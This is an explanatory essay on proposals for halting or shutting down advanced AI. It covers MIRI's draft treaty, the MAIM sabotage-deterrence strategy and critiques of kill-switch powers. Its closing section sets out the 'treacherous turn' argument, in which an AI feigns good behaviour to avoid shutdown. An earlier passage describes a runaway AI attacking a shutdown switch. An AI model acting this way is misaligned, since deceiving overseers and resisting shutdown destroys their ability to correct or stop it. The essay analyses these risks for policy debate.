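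*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book, argues that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would keep a treaty sincerely and help enforce it. It adds that some nations might not be convinced, so the treaty would still need real monitoring and enforcement. Persuasion would therefore secure most of the compliance, and force would be reserved for governments that remained unconvinced. However, a government that doesn't believe in the danger may also doubt that others believe in it enough to risk a nuclear war.

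MIRI's researchers have studied what governments would need in order to stop AI development. They call the technical, legal and institutional means an "off switch", which governments could build before agreeing to use it. Barnett and colleagues found that, besides control over chips, most plans for a halt required developers to secure their models and stop publishing the weights of dangerous ones. They wanted international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because delay would make tracking harder.

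### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, published their draft in November 2025. It has 15 articles and would stop development until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe to build, potentially decades later. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and update the detailed rules. The main limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses, are as follows:

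| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training between 10²² operations and the relevant ban | Requires advance notice, approved methods and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Needs no approval |
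| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The cap on new models is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 1047 would have applied and less than the 3 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The technical body could still permit larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

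Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, including running existing models.

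Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, but it would be much harder to enforce than a rule aimed only at giant data centers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. To find those smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers, who could receive asylum abroad.

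At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to power off the chips, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This shutdown power is much broader than any in the American or British proposals, because uncertainty would be enough to trigger it. The technical body could also pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

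Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable as well as to monitor. Scher and colleagues consider this useful because a credible threat to disable the chips discourages cheating. They also mention a stronger option, left out of the draft, in which the United States and China would install mutual kill switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

### The steps before force

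A country that suspected a violation would first raise it with the country concerned, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order an inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. The Council could then require extra monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware.

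Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come before any Protective Action, except in an emergency. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it requires credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and end the action once the threat is gone. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterward.

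These rules would make the use of force more predictable than the proposal in the *TIME* article would, but any member could still act on its own judgment, because the Council's recommendation isn't required and its review comes after the damage. The Council also decides by consensus, so while its only members are the United States and China, either could presumably block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. To address this, Scher and colleagues would have each country run its own intelligence and verification effort alongside the shared one.

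Only members of the treaty promise not to retaliate. Yudkowsky's hardest case was a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise.

The definitions also lower the threshold for using force. The draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development above the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would fall under that presumption, although millions of people have used such models without disaster. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing in that case, but the attacking state would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

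To leave the agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still be subject to force if it later pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. But a government might hesitate to join an agreement that it could leave only by giving up most of its AI hardware.

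### What a long halt would require

A cap on training computation would not limit AI's abilities for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Eventually consumer computers would be enough for such training, and inspecting data centers would no longer help.

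The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so they think tracking a large share of the most important people might be feasible.

Critics argue that a ban on this scale would require worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments slowed that spread without making everyone answer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison works better for chips, which inspectors can count, than for ideas about how to train AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think a race to superintelligence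 carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it might leave a handful of people in control of the technology.

The draft also leaves existing chips in place, which makes a sudden breach possible. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the cap. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database, could reach it in about 11 minutes and complete a run a thousand times larger than the cap in about eight days. That is not much longer than the time allowed for answering a complaint. On-site inspectors should notice sooner, unless the host country has expelled them. Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories would give other states perhaps a decade to respond to a breach, but it would also end the chips' useful work. Scher and colleagues judged verification good enough to make this destruction unnecessary.

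Their plan works best if it starts before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. In August 2025 they thought existing models probably could not do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But by April 2026, Yudkowsky said Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do as much harm as a state because it could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. If models like that already exist, governments would also need the more invasive controls on inference that the draft was meant to avoid.

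### Whether the conclusion follows

Some simple arithmetic shows what the case for a strike depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a rogue project would kill everyone if left alone, and *s* the share of that danger that a strike would remove. Let *q* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *d* the fraction of humanity that the war would kill. Counting only people alive today, the strike reduces expected deaths if

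*p* × *s* > *q* × *d*

Suppose a strike would halve the danger from an AI project but carry a 2% chance of a war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss from war is then 1% of humanity. If the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the strike prevents an expected loss of 5%, so it is worth the risk. If the project has a 1% chance, the strike prevents an expected loss of only 0.5%, so on average it would kill more people than it saves.

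On the forum LessWrong, readers of the *TIME* article identified this disagreement almost immediately. One put the danger from AI at around 1% and thought that most people who shared that estimate would find the proposals deranged, while nearly everyone who put it at 50% or more would support them. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. That is a good argument for research, but it doesn't settle whether to risk a war.

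Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and report that many experts put the risk about that high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. But these estimates cover AI development as a whole. A strike would target one data center, whose chance of producing a superintelligence might be far lower, particularly if it had only just crossed the cap. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, so the cap has to be set conservatively and enforced. He is willing to take the other risks largely because he is nearly certain of doom.

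The value of *s* depends partly on whether the strike works. Data centers are vulnerable. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones took out three belonging to the Russian company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. But a strike, like any other shutdown, can leave copies of the weights and rival projects untouched.

The risk of nuclear war attracted the most criticism in 2023. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his own policies would start a nuclear war. The headline was right about his priorities, since he put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But it made the choice sound more direct than it was, because he proposed accepting some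 risk of war, not starting a nuclear one.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that clear warnings would reduce the risk. He believes vague diplomatic language helped Hitler misjudge Britain's commitment to Poland in 1939, and that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. In his example, the United States and China would tell North Korea that its illegal data center terrified them and that they would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, because that would end badly for North Korea too, but he would go ahead with the strike even if he could not rule out a nuclear response.

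Other critics objected that the policy had no basis in law. One reader, commenting on a repost of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that treaties don't authorize force against a country that never signed them, unless that country attacks first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the reader said was also unlawful. Yudkowsky conceded that his plan would be extraordinary but insisted that it had to be, because a ban that needed every country's consent could never work.

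The arithmetic also leaves out the harm a halt would do. One LessWrong reader argued that if only advanced AI can cure aging, a 30-year ban would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths. This estimate assumes that AI would deliver the cure and that people would survive building the AI. But extinction would also prevent every future generation from being born, and anyone who counts those lives will accept a greater risk of war to avoid it.

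The most immediate problem is that no such treaty exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign one, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and shared information about data centers. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he did not expect governments to adopt his plan. A strike now would therefore have no ban to enforce and would look like an attack by one competitor on another. Proponents of MAIM accept that kind of rivalry and try to use it to encourage restraint.

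## The view that rival states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty. Its supporters hope that a state will not try to dominate its rivals through AI if it expects them to sabotage its project.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthening American industry, especially chipmaking.

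### The two fears behind MAIM

The argument starts with a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival might use the system to dominate other countries, or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the first government to act without waiting to find out which will happen, because either outcome threatens its survival.

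The fear of domination comes from the idea that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks suggested in a podcast interview for the legal site *Lawfare* that superintelligence might produce a good missile defense, or that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). A country whose missiles no longer deterred anyone would have to rely on the goodwill of the country that had superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would take no comfort in an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

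Governments might act on this fear even if it is mistaken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the possibility that a state would use AI supremacy to undermine another country's survival. It treats such supremacy as deeply uncertain but expects that foreign governments might still be extremely worried about it. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, is more skeptical in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, would still have to convert it into wealth and power, which may not be feasible. Chinese leaders who agreed with him would have much less reason to sabotage an American project.

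Both fears are greatest when AI systems begin to do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from research in which AI only assists. Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that starts running 100,000 AI researchers at 100 times human speed. In theory, that is the labor of 10 million people, although the AI researchers' experiments would still need chips and time. With so little human oversight, the company might also lose control of what it was building, so Hendrycks and Khoja think even its country's allies would be alarmed.

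MAIM deals with runaway AI only by preventing it. A government can weigh a threat to its data centers and back down. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an AI already outside human control is unlikely to do the same, and that threats of retaliation would not coerce it.

### Why sabotage would be relatively easy

A state that wanted to build superintelligence would have to protect a very large and delicate project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so big and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that fixed these weaknesses would spend time and money on protection while its competitors spent theirs on AI.

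Hendrycks and colleagues expect that burying data centers would make construction take several times as long as usual and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it once it was finished. Hendrycks also doubts that anyone could keep such a project secret, because satellites would detect the building work and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared.

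### Whether MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the default situation between great powers. They argue that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects and would have a strong motive to, so governments only have to recognize this. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique in AI Frontiers, summarizes their view as the claim that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance".

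The wording has softened since the launch. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's post announcing the paper, said that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. The revised paper of April 2025 says they "may threaten to sabotage" them, and denies that it advocates attacks. Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing a possible future, and that he did not think China was discussing anything like it yet. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay for *TIME* by MAIM's authors, says they expect MAIM to become the default regime as nations realize that they can threaten sabotage.

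On this account, the vulnerability to sabotage already exists, but deterrence would come only once leaders on both sides took superintelligence seriously, because a government that doesn't expect sabotage has no reason to hold back. Stokes's evidence suggests that shift may take a while in China, where AGI is rising on the policy agenda but does not guide the AI community as it does in Silicon Valley.

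Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that governments should encourage it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three premises, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
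2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%. That is too low to call MAIM the default, but an American president would be foolish to start a race without considering it. The recommendation needs a separate argument, because someone who thinks MAIM is likely might also think it would probably start a war.

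The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, wants governments to adopt the strategy. Its director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe actions that a state can take in a dispute. MAIM's ladder has five rungs:

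1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how close it is to finishing.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly degrade the work, so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Overt cyberattacks. A state openly disrupts a data center or its power supply.
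4. Kinetic attacks. The targets are the data center and the infrastructure that supports it.
5. Broader hostilities. A state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

Strikes are therefore the most severe measure aimed at AI itself. Hendrycks called them "pretty needless", since a state could instead disable the power plant that serves a data center. He and his coauthors also want states to improve their cyberattacks, so that a leader who wants to stop a project can try those before using missiles.

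A country without good options for milder action might go straight to more extreme measures. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Hendrycks expects the great powers to respond with sabotage to AI that could upset the military balance between them. Many other dangerous abilities would not lead states to escalate. He thinks a model with expert knowledge of virology, for example, would worry the great powers mainly because terrorists might use it, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

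### Keeping the standoff stable

A state that mistakes a rival's ordinary data center for a bid for dominance could start a needless war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures to make sabotage less likely and less dangerous.

Governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance. If both sides know that a cyberattack on an AI project is a warning about that project, the target is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. Each side would also learn how far the other was prepared to go.

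Companies would build large data centers far from cities. Hendrycks takes this from the nuclear idea of "city avoidance", in which the superpowers aimed their weapons at military bases instead of populations. A remote site would also need its own electricity, because disabling a power plant that also supplies a city would harm its residents. American companies have not followed this advice consistently. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis.

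Rivals would also let each other see what their data centers were doing. This arrangement would be modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Inspectors could confirm that a site was only serving customers, so no one would have a reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether they were following the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

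The least intuitive measure is to leave AI projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks thinks security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take American companies many years to build, make them less competitive and leave the world less stable. But the same strategy calls for better information security against rogue actors, so companies would in effect have to keep out terrorists while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence. Spies who can watch a project may also be able to copy its model.

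### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists MAIM among several AI proposals that borrow from nuclear history. Hendrycks says he uses the acronym largely for the allusion, and that AI will not simply repeat nuclear history.

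A state is safe under MAD as long as it does not attack, because the other side's weapons are for retaliation. Under MAIM, it may lose its data centers without having attacked anyone, because rivals act when they believe its AI project is about to threaten them, and they aim to stop the project before it is finished. Deterrence theorists call the first approach deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

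Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that, unlike nuclear deterrence, it doesn't require a state to be able to strike back after an attack, or the victim to know who sabotaged it. A company that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to pay for them, whoever is responsible. However, anonymous sabotage is a poor way to communicate. If engineers blame a software fault, their government won't learn that it has crossed a red line, and MAIM's escalation ladder depends on such warnings.

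MAIM's originators have sometimes included retaliation in it. Their *TIME* essay says the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". That wording also describes a threat by one country, while the paper describes a vulnerability that all the great powers share.

MAIM's supporters also have a shorter period in mind than the many decades over which MAD has helped prevent nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. Hendrycks could imagine the great powers eventually accepting a superintelligence project if it were multilateral or clearly shared the benefits.

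### How MAIM differs from enforcing a treaty

Yudkowsky's treaty and MAIM could both lead to a missile strike on a data center. One reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* thought Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal was "not too different" from MAIM's escalation ladder, if viewed abstractly enough. But under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, states would use force to uphold a shared rule, while under MAIM each state would act for its own survival.

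| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using force | A nuclear attack | A rival's AI project that seems an imminent threat | Evidence of forbidden work toward superintelligence |
| Main threat | Devastating retaliation | Sabotage, with strikes if it fails | Sanctions first, then sabotage or strikes |
| Agreement needed | No | No, though stabler forms include one | Yes |
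| Goal | No nuclear war | Several years' delay, then verified deterrence | A halt until superintelligence is safe to build |

MAIM also doesn't require governments to share Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, since they can still fear a rival whose superintelligence does exactly what it is told.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want many of the abilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The objection is weaker against Scher and colleagues' draft, which provides for both inspectors and force. But the draft caps the size of new training runs, while MAIM would let states far exceed that cap as long as their rivals don't see a bid for dominance.

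### The restatement of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay in reply to critics, including researchers at RAND who doubted that the threat of sabotage was credible. They argue that many of the problems critics attribute to MAIM come from the race to superintelligence itself. Poor intelligence about a rival's progress would make governments nervous even if no one had proposed MAIM, they say, and MAIM's stabilizing measures would at least give governments ways to avoid overreacting.

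They also dispute that the state threatening sabotage is the aggressor. In their view, it is defending itself against a rival whose pursuit of total dominance through AI is coercive. This is persuasive if the rival really is seeking dominance. But a government looking at a foreign data center can't easily tell whether it is part of such an effort or an ordinary commercial project, which is why so much of their case depends on transparency.

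The clearest red line for proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. But they also write that most leading AI companies are planning one, so for MAIM to work without an attack, the American government would probably have to hold back its own companies.

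Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that states must define every red line precisely. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Governments could begin with similar ambiguity about AI and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, governments would show what they would not tolerate through the early steps of escalation.

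The essay claims less for MAIM when a rival is determined to race. Threats would push the rival to spend money on protection and perhaps choose safer research methods. If it refused all inspections and fortified its data centers, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja write that those states could then consider "sober next steps", but do not say what the steps would be.

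Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) see deterrence as a route to cooperation. A state that can disable its rival's project can use that threat to demand inspections, and the rival has a reason to accept them if it fears sabotage. The simplest form of MAIM would need only the spies and hackers that great powers already employ, and more stable forms could develop from it.

### Government interest in 2026

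No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". But the strategy it recommends would use threats such as sanctions to protect American AI from theft and sabotage, whereas MAIM requires American AI to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes an alternative that also draws on the Cold War. It would deter conflict over AI by making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would have less to gain from sabotage. MAIM would then be much less effective. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that restraint is already the rational choice for both the United States and China.

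Stokes's August 2026 report comes closer to MAIM. He recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The Chinese portal China.com covered the report under a headline containing the phrase "reckless in the extreme". If Chinese officials read the report the same way, they might mistake Stokes's contingency planning for preparation for an attack.

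The two governments' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. They could use that channel to explain an escalation ladder if they wanted one. That fall, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, reportedly including how Washington should respond to AI incidents, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

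## The view that such powers would fail or do more harm than good

Some critics of shutdown powers expect them to work but worry about who would use them. Others, including the British government, expect them to achieve little.

### Turning the power on critics and competitors

A government with the power to switch off dangerous models could also use it on models it finds inconvenient. Journalists and campaigners use AI models in their work, so an order to stop a popular model could hamper many of them at once. Competitors would also have a reason to lobby for such an order, because stopping one company's model would send its customers to them. Because the British clause covers entire data centers, a minister who misused it could take banks and retailers offline along with the AI.

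Governments already misuse a similar power. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or armed conflict. India, a democracy with independent courts, accounted for 84.

American legislators faced this objection in 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper proposed emergency presidential powers over critical computer networks. Opponents called the proposal an internet kill switch. The senators' 2011 version stated that no official had the authority to shut down the internet. Congress did not pass either version.

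Secrecy would make abuse harder to catch. In February 2026 British MPs discussed the national security directions that ministers could give under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which Sobel attached his clause. An MP had asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinize even the redacted directions, and the minister had said yes. The minister later wrote, less definitely, that ministers would normally lay copies before Parliament, but that where national security prevented this, "alternative options for scrutiny could be used", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Sobel's clause would give MPs more information, since it would require ministers to report to them within seven days of a shutdown.

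Supporters can answer that both schemes have narrow triggers and allow a challenge in court. But under the US bill the order stays in force while the company appeals, so a government could keep a model offline for the week before an election even if it later lost the case. Legislators could fix this by making an order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few days, as American law does for emergency foreign intelligence wiretaps, but neither scheme currently has such a rule.

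A better reply is that governments will improvise if they have no proper power. The US Department of Commerce has already used export law against Anthropic's models. A statute that defines an emergency gives a court a standard for judging the government's conduct, although the AI Kill Switch Act would add to the older powers without replacing them.

### An off switch as a target

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Some American politicians wanted chips that could be tracked or disabled remotely, and Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there. Reber argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control, and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with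 built-in access for the American government. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. He rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people lock their phones remotely, because that feature is optional and under the owner's control.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this position, because Chinese buyers who think Washington can switch off its chips have good reason to buy Huawei's. But security researchers with no such commercial interest had made much the same argument about electricity meters. In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that utilities were about to install hundreds of millions of smart meters that could cut off a home's power remotely. An attacker who gained control of the commands could black out a country without attacking its power stations.

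The danger would be similar for AI chips because Nvidia supplies most of the world's compute. Someone who broke into Nvidia's switch might be able to stop hospital and bank systems in many countries at once. A runaway AI with strong hacking skills might also attack the switch, which is presumably why the US bill treats sabotage of a shutdown instruction as an emergency in itself.

This objection is much weaker against the bills that legislators have drafted. Both bills rely on a company's own staff, who can already turn off their machines, so they give attackers few new ways in. The British clause does add a secure channel for government directions, and an attacker might forge one. Staff could call back to confirm a direction, and regular drills would teach them what a genuine one looks like. Designers of a switch inside the chip could require approval from several separate parties so that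 one stolen key would not be enough to trigger it, though every extra approval would slow a real shutdown.

### Why the British government refused

The Cabinet Office rejected the peers' kill switch on September 11, 2026, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its main reason was that people abroad could still develop or misuse a model that Britain had blocked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the switch would offer little protection, because Britons would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US", according to Slashdot.

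Even a system that runs partly in Britain might keep running after a British shutdown order. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that banks and trading firms pay for systems that keep working when a data center fails. If officials shut down the British site, the traffic may move to another country. An AI agent, a system that can act by itself, may also have started jobs that continue without it in other companies' software.

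But the Cabinet Office's answer does not fully address the proposal. Blocking access would protect British users from a model that runs elsewhere. The clause would also let ministers order a British data center to shut down, which would matter a good deal if a runaway AI were attacking hospitals from there. The objection is also much weaker for the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

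Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed powers but thought they solved only "half the problem". He argued that Britain's reliance on foreign technology has given other governments and companies "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure and defense systems (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). ITPro also cites a survey by Proton, which sells private email and storage, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Boost and Proton both stand to gain from such worries. Still, the American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 showed that the risk is real.

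Boost wants the government to favor British products when it buys technology. In June 2026, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy, according to the website of the MP Valerie Vaz. Building AI in Britain would give the country control over shutting it down, but British AI could run out of control just as easily as American AI.

Heavy regulation can also limit access to new models in countries that depend on foreign developers. Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, and cites research that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases there and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. British companies need the newest models partly to defend against cyberattacks. In October, for example, researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a security flaw in PHP, a programming language used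 by an estimated 70% of websites. Developers that feared a sudden shutdown might hold back more models, though the study measured delays under existing rules and does not show how developers would respond to an emergency power.

The government's own plan relies on testing and preparation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, set it out on October 12 in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and considering how to get companies to report near misses. Narayan accepted that the government could not leave the assessment of these risks to the companies alone, but his statement included no proposal for a power to shut anything down.

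By the end of November the government's position had moved closer to that of the peers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which people could tell when AI was going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Stepping in would probably require some means of stopping the system. An international agreement would also address the objection about reach, if the countries that host most of the chips signed it.

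### False security

An emergency power might make companies and legislators less careful. A company with an approved off switch could release a model it would otherwise have held back, and legislators could decide that they had dealt with the problem. Governor Newsom raised a similar worry about false confidence when he vetoed California's bill. Mark Beall argued for the US bill by saying that good brakes let cars go fast, which is the effect these critics fear.

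Economists have studied this effect in actual cars. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that new safety equipment saved no lives overall because American drivers responded by taking more risks. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts did save lives, and found no significant evidence that drivers who wore them became careless. Their finding is only partly reassuring about AI, because a reckless driver may die in the crash, while most of the harm from a runaway AI would fall on people outside the company that built it.

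Preparing for a shutdown can itself be a form of prevention, because a company that had to rehearse one would have to find out where its AI systems run, what data and tools they can reach, and whose credentials they use. A-Team Insight argues that companies need to know these things, but many don't. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

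The charge of false security applies more to the US bill than to the British clause, because the bill doesn't require drills. The peers also proposed testing certain AI products before release, so they were not relying on the switch alone.

### An AI that waits

Some of the people most worried about runaway AI doubt that an off switch would work. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until a shutdown could no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

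According to this argument, being switched off would make it harder for an AI to achieve almost any goal. An AI that understands this and expects a shutdown to succeed would do better to cooperate, earn trust and let people depend on it than to rebel now. Observers therefore learn little from its good behavior, because a safe AI would behave the same way.

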